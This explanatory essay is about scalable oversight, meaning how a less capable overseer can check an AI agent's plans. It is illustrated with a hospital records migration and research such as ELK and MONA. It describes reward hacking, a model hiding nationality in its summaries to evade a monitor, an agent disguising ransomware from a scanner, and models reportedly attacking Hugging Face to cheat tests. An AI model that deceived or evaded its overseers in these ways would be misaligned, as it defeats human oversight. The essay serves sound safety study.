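# How a Less Capable Overseer Can Check a More Capable Agent's Plans

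## The problem of approving a plan one could not have made

People often approve plans that they could not have made themselves. A school board signs off on a building that none of its members could design, and a patient consents to an operation that only the surgeon understands. As AI systems take on longer and harder work, people are in the same position when they approve the systems' plans. AI safety researchers call the study of how to supervise such systems scalable oversight.

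Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want), illustrates the difficulty with the example of a particle accelerator. An AI proposes a design for the accelerator and justifies it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. The people in charge can approve the design and see what happens, but then they risk the machine, and perhaps more, on reasoning that no one has checked. Or they can refuse anything they do not understand. A standing policy of refusal, though it looks safe, permanently gives up a large share of what the AI could do, because the designs that people cannot follow include many that they could never have found.

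Neither policy depends on how good the particular design is. A useful check would have to distinguish good designs from bad ones and take much less work than learning to design accelerators.

### The terms

The overseer is the less capable party, human or AI, that must approve or reject a plan. The agent is the more capable party, usually an AI system, that proposes it. A plan is a sequence of proposed actions and the agent's reasons for them, so a blueprint for an accelerator would be incomplete as a plan without the physics behind it. The checking budget is the time, money and computation that the overseer can use before deciding.

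Trust here means the overseer's estimate of the probability that the agent is not trying to mislead it or cause harm. This estimate covers the agent's aims but not its competence, so an overseer could trust an agent completely and still have reason to check its work for mistakes. The capability gap is how far the agent exceeds the overseer in knowledge, computation or skill on the task.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of AI research as understanding a process and exercising informed control over it. A manager who approves a document without understanding it has some control, but not informed control.

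Scalable oversight has two standard definitions, both cited in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Amodei and colleagues described it in 2016 as the problem of using limited human oversight effectively when training AI. Bowman and colleagues described it in 2022 as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the relevant skills. The first definition concerns overseers' limited attention, and the second concerns their limited ability. Bodkin and colleagues expect attention to run out long before AI output exceeds what experts can understand. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code.

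### Knowledge, computation and skill

An agent can be ahead of its overseer in quite different ways.

A mechanic tells a driver that the noise under the car comes from a worn wheel bearing. The gap between them is one of knowledge, which is in principle the easiest kind to close, because the mechanic can tell the driver what he doesn't know. But the driver then depends on the mechanic's honesty, unless he can confirm the diagnosis independently.

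When the gap between overseer and agent is in computation, both may have the same facts. A driver with a complete road map and a table of traffic speeds could find the fastest route across a city by comparing all the routes, as his phone does in a second, but he cannot do that much arithmetic before he has to leave.

A gap in skill can remain even when both sides have the same facts and plenty of time. A patient can study an X-ray for an hour and still not see the fracture that a radiologist spotted in ten seconds. Years of practice have taught the radiologist what to notice, and she may not be able to put much of it into words.

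Theorists have mostly worked with the gap in computation because it is the easiest to treat mathematically. In the early theory of debate, a procedure in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, the human could solve only problems in the class P, roughly those that a computer can finish in a reasonable time even as they grow large. The AI could solve problems that are complete for PSPACE, a much harder class that includes finding perfect play in various board games. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) makes the good objection that no machine, however advanced, is likely to solve the worst cases of such problems. When an AI seems to solve them, as AlphaFold seems to when it predicts protein structures, it has probably learned something about the cases that actually occur.

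If that is right, much of what looks like superior computation is closer to the radiologist's trained eye. This makes the overseer's job harder, because an overseer can recheck the steps of a long calculation, but a learned sense of what usually works may come with no steps to check.

### How training shapes the agent

An overseer might doubt an agent's honesty partly because of how developers make these systems. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its developers first fit it to a huge amount of writing, then train it by reward. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model can act as an agent when it is connected to tools such as a command line or a web browser.

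The score is nearly always a stand-in for what the developers want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the examples of user ratings, which stand in for helpful conversation, and passing tests, which stands in for working code. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task well. In one early case, a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball learned to hover in front of it, which fooled the human observer. Newer systems take more extreme steps. Rogero reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to cheat on their tests.

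The claw is the more instructive case for plan approval because the flaw in its scoring was the limit of what a person could see. If developers reward an agent whenever a reviewer approves its plan, training will favour plans that get approval. Those plans will be good only to the extent that reviewers can tell good plans from bad ones, and a capability gap limits their ability to do so. Training can therefore favour bad plans that look good to reviewers, even if the agent has no wish to deceive.

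Many current models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. An overseer who reads it may find reasons that the finished plan leaves out. For example, Rogero reproduces passages in which OpenAI models in training openly considered making a checking function always return "true".

### Two ways to be wrong

An overseer can err by approving a harmful plan or by rejecting a good one. The first error gets more attention, but a method that counted only harmful approvals would give a perfect score to an overseer who rejected every plan.

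*ReplayRCA* (2026) includes a test in which an AI supervisor watches an AI agent do office work in a simulated company. Before each action that cannot be undone, the supervisor either lets the agent proceed or substitutes its own action, but it can make only one substitution per run. The supervisor is told that it will lose credit both for disrupting a run that was going to succeed and for letting a mistake through.

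An overseer who becomes stricter without knowing more about the plans approves fewer harmful ones but also rejects more good ones. Becoming more lenient has the opposite effect. To reduce both errors at once, the overseer has to learn more about each plan, which is the purpose of the checking budget.

Approving a bad plan and rejecting a good one rarely do equal harm. Rejecting a sound accelerator design may set physics back a few years. For other plans, delay is the more harmful outcome, and an overseer who assumes that rejection does no harm will reject too many plans.

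### Four hundred steps, forty checks

Suppose a hospital wants to move its patient records from an old computer system to a new one. An agent studies both systems and proposes a plan of 400 steps. Some steps copy tables, others translate drug codes or merge duplicate patient records, one switches the pharmacy to the new system, and near the end the plan erases the old servers. The hospital's reviewer has time to examine 40 steps closely and can only skim the other 360.

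All three gaps are present. The agent has read the old system's documentation and knows what the system's undocumented abbreviations mean. It has compared every field in every record, which the reviewer could not do in a lifetime. It may also have a sense of which ways of arranging a migration tend to fail, which a newcomer could not get from the documentation or the records.

The limit of 40 is partly the hospital's own choice. Chan and colleagues distinguish an organisation's capacity for oversight, meaning its expertise, labour and tools, from the oversight it achieves, because organisations sometimes decide that checking costs too much. The hospital could hire a second reviewer, or split the checking among many AI helpers, an approach known as amplification.

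Real hospitals change records systems, and it regularly causes trouble. When the American hospital group UPMC did so in October 2026, one woman told reporters that staff could not find the records of her husband's recent surgery (WPXI, *UPMC patients report problems with new electronic health record system*, 2026). The best-documented case is the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which began replacing its records system in October 2020 at a hospital in Spokane, Washington. The faults there did not depend on a scheming AI, so the case is a useful guide to how much can go wrong without dishonesty.

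### Why a plan is harder to judge than an answer

An overseer has to decide on a plan before much of what matters about it has happened, whereas an AI's answer to an arithmetic question is complete and already right or wrong when the overseer checks it.

At VA, an error in the new system's code sent wrong drug identifiers to a shared database. Hospitals still on the old system used that database to check new prescriptions against a patient's other drugs and allergies. Case (2024), in *Statement of Deputy Inspector General David Case*, told a congressional subcommittee that the wrong identifiers dated back as far as October 2020. Staff at one of the old-system hospitals noticed the problem on March 31, 2023, almost two and a half years later. Tests had covered the transmission of data from the new system to the database, but nobody had verified what a doctor on the old system would see. By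 September 2023, the department counted about 250,000 patients at risk from this and related transmission errors. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, similarly found that in the first deployment VA had tested the migrated data for accuracy, but clinicians still had trouble with its quality.

Two steps can also interact badly even when each is sensible on its own. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Medication Management Deficiencies after the New Electronic Health Record Go-Live* (2022) describes an example from Spokane. The new system took contact details for some patients from the Department of Defense, and some of these were out of date. Hospital staff corrected them by hand, but the system restored the old details every midnight. A reviewer could read a step that links the two databases and another that lets staff correct addresses, and find nothing wrong with either. The import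 also failed for post office box addresses, which VA's mail-order pharmacy needed to deliver medicines. A plan of 400 steps has 79,800 pairs of steps, and a reviewer who looks closely at 40 steps sees both members of only 780 pairs.

Some steps cannot be undone, and others can be undone only slowly. The software company Oracle Health repaired the drug-identifier error a week after its discovery, but the repair applied only to new prescriptions. When Case testified ten months later, the data for about 120,000 patients were still wrong. In February 2025 the inspectors closed their recommendation to correct the data, and that August they closed the last of their nine recommendations, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally*. Harm to a patient may not be reversible. Case described a patient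 who went without prednisone because the old system did not show the latest prescription, and who ended up in an emergency room. He called the drug critical and lifesaving in that patient's situation.

An overseer has to check an irreversible step before the agent takes it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls a request for approval that comes after a permanent action "notification rather than control". Before the agent erases the old servers, the hospital's reviewer has to decide whether it should.

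Rejecting a plan also gets more complicated once it is under way. VA paused its rollout in April 2023, after reaching five medical centres, and announced in December 2024 that it would resume in mid-2026, according to GAO's *Electronic Health Record Modernization* (2025). The pause may well have been right, but it left the department running two systems side by side, and the drug errors had arisen in the exchange of data between them.

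A further difficulty is that a plan only describes what the agent will do. The step "translate the drug codes" may be correct as written, while the command that carries it out contains one wrong setting. Software developers who work with coding agents meet this problem daily. One developer in *Waypoint* (2026) had seen an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave them out of the program. Another would read at most a page of a plan before accepting it, which is far less checking than the hospital can do. The developers' accounts also suggest that a polished plan can hide how uncertain its premises are. Waiting for the finished product does not solve this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors, and that some of those errors are irreversible by then.

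### What the overseer needs to know

Whether the hospital's reviewer should approve the plan depends on whether 40 close checks, or as many as the hospital could afford, can give the reviewer enough understanding of a plan they could not have written. The checks might be enough, just as a person who could never compose a crossword can still confirm that every answer fits. But the important facts may be spread across all 400 steps, so that no small selection of steps contains them.

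The effort needed to reach that understanding also depends on trust and on the capability gap. If the reviewer believes that the agent is honest and only slightly better informed than the hospital's own technicians, the checks have to catch accidents. If the agent may be dishonest, the reviewer has to consider that it chose where to put the flaw and may have a fair idea of which 40 steps a reviewer would pick. A wider gap makes each check less informative, because the reviewer can examine the faulty step and see nothing wrong with it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes work by Engels and colleagues, who have begun to quantify this relation by treating the probability of successful oversight as a function of the gap between the overseer and the system it oversees.

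## What an overseer must understand before approving a plan

Suppose the hospital's reviewer spends an hour on the step of the migration plan that merges duplicate patient records. Afterward, they will understand some things about the step but not others. The hospital's standard determines whether that is enough for approval.

A strict hospital would require the reviewer to know everything the agent knows that bears on whether the step is a good idea, while a more relaxed one would require only enough knowledge to rule out serious harm. A hospital could also have the reviewer approve only steps whose merit they can foresee, so the agent would have to plan accordingly.

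### Knowing what the agent knows

In 2016 Christiano described what he called the informed oversight problem. Suppose an overseer trains an agent to write original stories by rating what it produces, and the agent copies a plot from an obscure book. The overseer likes the story and rates it highly, unaware that the plot was copied, because only a search through a huge number of books would reveal it.

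In Christiano's version, the overseer is smarter than the agent but doesn't know which book the agent copied from. In *Informed oversight*, a wiki entry from the same year, jessicat makes the general point that the agent, while choosing its output, may think thoughts that the overseer never has. Ratings lead the agent to do its best only if it believes that the highest-rated output is also the best one. This condition can fail if the agent knows even one relevant fact that the overseer doesn't.

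Sometimes the agent can supply the missing fact. In one of jessicat's examples, the agent hands in a partly filled Sudoku grid, and the overseer has to judge whether it belongs to a valid solution. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but if the puzzle has many solutions, its own probably won't match the agent's. The agent can show that its grid is valid by filling in the rest. In another example, the agent hands in a picture of a cat, and the overseer wants to be sure that it contains no hidden message. A commenter on *Informed oversight*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, pointed out that anyone who can decode a hidden message can easily prove it is there, but there is no short proof that a picture contains none.

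The migration plan contains claims of both kinds. The agent can produce a table to support the claim that every old drug code has a counterpart in the new system, but it has nothing comparable to support the claim that no step will ever separate a patient from their allergy record.

An overseer can sometimes recover the missing fact by watching the agent work. If the agent looks the fact up in an outside source, the overseer can check a log of the documents it opened. If the agent learned the fact during training, the only trace is in the model's internal numbers, and finding it there is a task for interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations.

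Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* suggests accepting that the overseer will rarely catch the agent, and making the penalty large enough to compensate. If the overseer opens one book at random out of ten million to check for copying, a penalty ten million times the gain from copying would make it unprofitable on average. For this to work, the agent must understand the penalty, and the overseer must be able to estimate the chance of detection and list a set of hints, at least one of which would expose the offence. Even then, the scheme works through incentives over many attempts, so a reviewer with one plan to judge would open one book, almost certainly find nothing, and approve the plan.

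Christiano (2019), in *Towards formalizing universality*, tried to define an overseer that would not have this problem. His definition compares two sets of beliefs. It would be natural to require that the overseer's belief about every quantity be more accurate than the agent's, but no overseer could satisfy that, because even learning a true fact pushes some of one's other beliefs the wrong way. So Christiano brings in an onlooker and considers whom the onlooker would trust. Write E for the onlooker's expectations, E₁ for the overseer's and E₂ for the agent's. The overseer epistemically dominates the agent if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

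E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

The condition means that whatever the onlooker learns about the overseer's and the agent's beliefs, the onlooker's best guess about X is still the overseer's. For example, let X be the share of patient records that will survive the merge intact. The onlooker learns that the overseer expects 99% and the agent expects 90%. If the onlooker's estimate stays at 99%, the condition holds in this case. If the onlooker lowers their estimate to 95% because of the agent's figure, they think the agent knows something the overseer has missed, so the overseer does not dominate the agent.

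An agent may withhold its beliefs, so the definition cannot depend on asking it. Christiano instead counts any belief that one could reasonably ascribe to the agent from its behaviour or workings. For example, if a program outputs 1 for a certain number and would have output 0 if the number were not prime, then in this sense it knows that the number is prime, even if it cannot report this. Christiano calls a family of overseers universal if, for every computation, the matching overseer dominates all the beliefs that one could reasonably ascribe to that computation. The overseer must become more powerful as the agent does, because no fixed overseer can dominate every larger computation. Christiano hopes that it could remain only slightly more powerful than the agent.

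A universal overseer would solve the plagiarism case, since it would know about the copied book if the agent did. In Christiano's example, an agent designs a computer with a backdoor, and the overseer knows about the backdoor if it would really work. The agent could still fool the overseer by luck, if it acted on an assumption that the overseer thought silly but that turned out to be true. The overseer has to know the facts that the agent knows, but it doesn't have to understand everything about how the agent works. Linear regression, a standard way of fitting a line to data, saves its user a lot of work, but Christiano thinks it probably knows nothing that the user doesn't.

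Methods that work for reasons nobody can state are hard to oversee. Suppose training searched through many programs and kept one that predicted past cases well. The overseer can't dismiss its conclusions just because they are obscure, since its record is a reason to take them seriously. If the program deduces its conclusions from a few axioms, the overseer can check how well the axioms have predicted and then follow the deductions. A program that simulates a room atom by atom is harder to follow. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the simulation implies a great deal about them, but none of its variables are labeled with their names, so the overseer has to work out which atoms make up each person. Christiano worries most about programs that reason in ways alien to people and may have no clean explanation. He hopes that interpreting such a program would not be much harder than finding it was,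 though he calls this part of his discussion speculative.

His definition also depends on who the onlooker is. Google's engineers might reasonably conclude that their overseer dominates an agent, while a user who knows something they don't might reasonably disagree.

### Asking the agent what it knows

If the overseer can't find out independently what the agent knows, it might ask the agent. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, studied what it would take to get an honest answer.

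In one example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for people to operate. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes in a camera's view and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would then record. People can watch this video even though they can't follow the actions. The AI searches for sequences whose predicted video people would like.

Unfortunately, the video can show a safe diamond even when the diamond is gone, because a fake on the pedestal or a screen in front of the camera would look the same. Extra cameras help only until the search finds a plan that fools all of them. Yet the predictor could hardly forecast what the camera will show after the screen goes up unless it represented the screen somewhere in its computations. The system therefore already contains the fact that would change the overseers' minds. If they could ask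 whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and get an honest answer, they could reject the plan without understanding it.

Developers could make such questions possible by adding a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers in ordinary language. They would train it on cases so simple that people are sure what happened, and hope it stays honest on harder ones. But two quite different reporters would do equally well in that training.

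The direct translator looks up what the predictor has concluded and puts it in human terms. For example, the predictor may keep track of what is at every point in space, and the translator turns this into "inside the vault" or "out of the country". The human simulator instead works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video, and reports that. As long as people judge the training cases correctly, both give the same answers and get the same score. If people make mistakes, the simulator scores better because it repeats them.

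When a thief uses a screen good enough to fool everyone, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator reports that it is still there. A reviewer who consults the simulator gets the opinion they would have formed anyway, along with false assurance that the agent agrees.

Christiano and colleagues looked for a solution by playing two roles. A builder proposes a way of training an honest reporter, and a breaker describes a possible situation in which that training would produce a dishonest one.

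The builder first suggests having a person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label the cases truthfully. If the camera's software has a hundred flaws, the operator might exploit one that the observers don't think of, so a reporter that imitates them would now get some training cases wrong. The breaker answers with a reporter that imitates an observer who checks for all hundred flaws. It would do as well as the honest reporter in training but would still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

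The builder proposes that AI assistants teach people the missing physics. The breaker objects that people learn through explanations and experiments, which may be a much less efficient way to acquire the same knowledge than training a model. For example, a system that predicts how proteins fold may take far fewer resources to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. With a limited budget, people would still know less than the predictor.

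The builder then tries to skip the explanations and search directly for the changes to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. But the picture that predicts best might not include diamonds or robbers. People who adopted it could predict the video and still be unable to tell whether the diamond was there.

After these failures, the builder stops looking for better training cases and tries penalising complexity, since a dishonest reporter that simulates a human has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. If the predictor is large enough, however, translating it is more complex than simulating a person, so the penalty would favour the dishonest reporter.

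Another proposal penalises reporters that wait for the finished video before answering. The breaker imagines a thief who first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Rigging the camera settles what people will believe before the theft itself is settled. A reporter penalised for waiting could therefore learn to answer from what people will believe.

Penalizing computation was a more promising approach for the builder. The predictor has already done much of the computation a translator needs, and Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a clever set of training cases in which answering honestly would take less computation than simulating a human's answers.

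These rules are harsh on the builder, because one coherent counterexample defeats a proposal, however unlikely it is. Several of the methods might produce honest reporters in practice, but none guarantees it. Christiano and colleagues adopted the rules because they fear that techniques that work on AI systems of roughly human ability could fail with little warning soon after systems pass that level. A reporter is worth having for the questions a reviewer can't check, but until someone has a better argument for its honesty, the reviewer should give its answers to those questions much less weight than its answers to questions they can check.

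### Ruling out serious harm

An overseer who looks only for serious harm may not need to know most of what the agent knows, including anything that only makes the plan faster or cheaper. If the agent copies tables of patient data in an unusual order, the reason doesn't matter as long as no data is lost. Similarly, the owners of a power plant run by an AI could detect many serious failures by checking whether the plant produces electricity.

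Christiano replies that any part of a plan that the overseer doesn't understand could be harmful, even if it looks routine. Suppose an agent defends a computer network, and its owner rewards it whenever there is no sign of an attack. The agent can earn the reward by disabling whatever would produce such a sign. The owner might watch every bit that crosses the network and learn almost nothing, because a damaging sequence of bits can look just like a harmless one. The owner also can't refuse every action that has consequences they don't understand, because every action has some.

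This requires the overseer to know most of what the agent knows, but not all of it. Christiano and colleagues consider only plain questions with unambiguous answers, such as whether a diamond is in a room, and argue that honest answers to these might be enough for using AI safely. A reviewer who is told that an allergy record will be lost can stop the plan without learning how that would happen. But the reviewer has to think to ask about allergy records, and the answer has to be honest.

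Even an overseer who knows which harm to look for can miss it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, had to approve or reject invented loan applications without regard to the applicant's nationality. The model first rewrote each application to leave out nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. A separate model read everything it wrote and penalised any explicit or implicit discussion of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality matched the correct decision every time and the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70% of the time, which meant the model could get more reward by discriminating.

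After ordinary training, the monitor found almost nothing to penalise, yet the model's decisions were better than anyone could have made without knowing nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the model's performance fell sharply. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. One applicant was a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 who wanted to borrow $5,000. The model described her debt-to-income ratio as very low when the application listed her as Welsh, but warned that she had very little disposable income when it listed her as English. Neither summary mentioned nationality, and a reviewer who read only one of them would have had little reason to suspect anything.

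The researchers think the model was reluctant to mention nationality before their training began, so the monitor may not have taught it to hide this information. In one run, they accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still encoded the information instead. If they are right, an agent can conceal information even without pressure from a check.

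Crude checks sometimes catch harms that nobody foresaw. Farquhar and colleagues imagine that an agent being trained to make money discovers ransomware, software that locks people's files until they pay. An ordinary scanner on outgoing code would probably catch it, even if the overseer had never considered ransomware. But if the developers then use the scanner's alarms to train the agent, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. A hospital can therefore trust a check for lost records more if the developers have not trained the agent against a similar check.

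### Approving only what one can foresee

Farquhar and colleagues tested a method called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). It changes what the agent learns, so that training no longer rewards plans whose merit the overseer cannot see. It does not make the overseer better informed.

In a plan of T steps, ordinary training adjusts the choice at step i to increase the total reward from that step to the end, rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T, usually with later rewards discounted. An early step that looks pointless or odd can therefore get credit for a much later success, even if nobody understands the connection. MONA adjusts the choice to increase only rᵢ + Aᵢ, where rᵢ is the immediate reward and Aᵢ is the overseer's forecast of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to act with the distant future in mind, but only in ways the overseer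 expects to be useful.

In the loan experiment, the model trained with MONA did not use nationality, and its decisions were about as good as they could be without it. Both versions of the model received the same supervision, but under ordinary training, the reward for a correct decision also reinforced the way the model had written the summary.

Farquhar and colleagues found the same pattern in a programming task. The model wrote ten test cases for a problem, then a program that had to pass them. A grader rewarded tests for being correct but not for covering the problem well. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass, and its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, its measured score was lower but its programs were better. The setting was somewhat artificial because the researchers had instructed the model to start as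 a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

They also built a simple grid world that resembles the diamond vault. An agent earns a point for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects this. An agent trained to maximize reward over many steps learned to park one block in front of the camera so it could score twice. An agent trained with MONA pushed one block into the hole and finished. Adding noise to the overseer's forecasts made the MONA agent less reliable, but even with a lot of noise, the researchers found a training horizon at which it did the task well without cheating.

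The forecast has to come before the result. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers replaced the forecast with a trial run. A fixed copy of the model read the summary and made the decision, and a good decision counted as approval. The hidden signals came back. Something similar could happen if an overseer relied on better-informed forecasters. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a prediction market, whose traders might notice the coded nationality and correctly bet on a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed.

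MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that fit into a single step. In the programming task, for example, the model could have written a program that recognised each test and printed the expected output. An agent trained with MONA also still has an incentive to persuade the overseer to make a high forecast. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, but they don't know how small the steps would have to be for a very capable agent.

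A hospital usually uses an agent that someone else has trained, but its reviewer can apply the same rule to the agent's plan, approving a step only for reasons they can see before it runs. An agent that planned to erase the old servers would have to include earlier steps for comparing the two systems and testing a backup, and the reviewer would have to be able to see what those steps were for. The reviewer would reject an unusual order for copying the tables unless the agent could explain it, even if the order was excellent.

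The main drawback of this rule is that an agent may miss good plans whose value its overseer cannot foresee. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol, now known as Move 37, that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to find this move, because no human overseer would have forecast its value. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of January 2025, reasoning that those systems could do only limited harm. The attack on Hugging Face eighteen months later weakens that reason.

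People also rely heavily on things that work for reasons they don't know. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain. Christiano thinks this kind of knowledge is important to intelligent behaviour in general. An overseer could relax the rule and approve steps because similar ones have worked before. But then the agent may again know something the overseer does not, such as how this particular step differs from the ones it resembles. How much an overseer should give up to avoid that risk depends on how much it trusts the agent.

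### Trusting a stronger player

People sometimes rely on moves they don't understand, and with good reason. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in any domain too complicated for perfect play. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, could play equally well by making those moves. Its programmers were worse at chess than it was, so they couldn't predict its every move, but they could be more confident that it would win than about any particular move it would make.

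In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) compares this to getting a lift to the airport from a friend in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict the turns but can confidently predict the destination. None of the standards above would allow the passenger to get in the car on that basis, because the passenger doesn't know what the driver knows about the streets and can't tell in advance why a particular turn is a good one.

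In Yudkowsky's example, the passenger does know that the friend driving wants them to catch the flight, plans well enough to get them to the airport, and knows the city. If the friend wanted to go somewhere else, skill and local knowledge would only make the passenger more likely to end up there.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses a thought experiment to show how much of the overseer's confidence comes from knowing the agent's goal. Before each move, a person playing against Deep Blue estimates how likely it is to play each legal move. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities, so the person has the same expectations about either program's next move. But if Deep Blue plays a move they thought unlikely, they should conclude that it has found an advantage they missed and that their own position is worse than they believed, whereas if RandomBlue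 plays the same move, they should expect to win sooner.

Likewise, if the hospital knows that the agent is competent and wants a safe migration, a surprising step in its plan is mild evidence that the agent has spotted a problem the reviewer missed. If the agent is competent but has some other goal, the step is evidence that it serves that goal. The reviewer cannot tell which case they are in from the agent's competence alone. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics 1* argues for a version of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an artificial agent's intelligence is independent of its ultimate goals. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* makes the same point by contrasting two skills. Minds that are very good at prediction will tend to agree, because there is only one world to predict, but minds that are very good at steering the world may steer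 it toward different outcomes.

Deep Blue's programmers had unusually good grounds for believing it was trying to win. Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection* explains that they could infer this from how the program searched through possible games. AlphaGo's move 37 was safe to rely on for a similar reason. The rules of Go define winning exactly, and AlphaGo's training rewarded nothing else. Nobody can define a good hospital migration that precisely, and an agent's developers know only what they rewarded, which may differ from what the agent learned to pursue.

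The hospital could try to infer the agent's goal from its record. Arbital allows that if an agent's past actions have consistently led to one kind of result, that result may well be its goal. Fifty safe migrations would be good evidence that the agent knows how to do the job, but weaker evidence of its aims, because an agent that behaved well only to gain the hospital's trust would have the same record.

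## When checking is cheaper than producing

If the hospital's reviewer can't tell from the agent's record what the agent is trying to do, they have to look at the plan itself. A common reason for optimism is that checking work is easier than producing it. People can judge meals they couldn't cook, so perhaps a reviewer can judge a migration they couldn't have planned.

The argument assumes that a short check exists, that it tests the property the overseer cares about, and that the agent did not select its output to pass the check.

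### Answers that come with a short check

Computer scientists have a precise version of the claim. Suppose the hospital wants to move 30 wards to the new system over five nights, and wards that share staff can't move on the same night. Anyone can check a proposed schedule by looking at each of the 435 pairs of wards. Finding a schedule may be much harder, because there are 5³⁰ (about 10²¹) ways to assign the wards to nights.

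The schedule is a certificate, a piece of evidence that makes a "yes" answer quick to confirm. A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if it has a fast checking procedure and the answer for an input is yes exactly when the procedure accepts some certificate not much longer than the input. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P, the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly without a certificate. If they are right, some answers are quick to check but not quick to find.

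John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has pointed out that we can't conclude from NP that checking is easy in general, because NP contains only questions whose "yes" answers are easy to check. This leaves open whether a migration plan, like a ward schedule, is easy to check.

A mathematical result from July 2026 shows how wide the gap can be. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about maps that use polynomials to send each point of a space to another point. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable to find a map in three dimensions that breaks this rule:

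F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

A short calculation gives a determinant of −2 everywhere. But the map sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. For example, the last coordinate of the second point's image is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), calls this "an extremely quick verification". He thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map. More than a thousand coefficients of the determinant have to vanish at once, far more than the number of coefficients in the map that can be adjusted.

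Anyone can confirm the counterexample without understanding it or trusting whoever found it, so neither the capability gap nor the agent's honesty matters. But the check doesn't show why the map works. Tao wrote his post to understand that, and he still had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for one of the steps.

How hard a plan is to check also depends on what information the overseer already has. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of grading a model's answers to hard mathematics questions. A small grading model that could see the correct answers scored 0.97 for agreement with the true grades, where 1 is perfect agreement. DeepSeek v3, a model about 400 times larger, scored only 0.72 when it had to grade without the correct answers, which the reviewer of a new plan also lacks.

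### Checking the right statement

Few mathematical results can be confirmed with a page of arithmetic. For longer proofs, mathematicians can use a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) used one called Isabelle to check Alpöge's map. AI helped them construct the proof, but a reader doesn't have to trust the AI's work, because Isabelle checked the result.

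The reader still has to confirm that the theorem Isabelle accepted is the one they had in mind. If the formula for the determinant had been wrong, Isabelle could have certified a true statement about the wrong quantity. Ramos and colleagues therefore also proved that the entries in their formal determinant are the actual partial derivatives of the map. They defined what it means for a map to have a polynomial inverse, proved that this map has none, and made no claim about the two-dimensional conjecture. The reader has to study these definitions and statements but can skip the proof.

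The hospital could state some of its requirements just as exactly. For example, every allergy entry in the old system must appear under the same patient in the new one. It would be much harder to define a migration that leaves patients no worse off. VA's tests did not go beyond data transmission, and they missed the drug errors.

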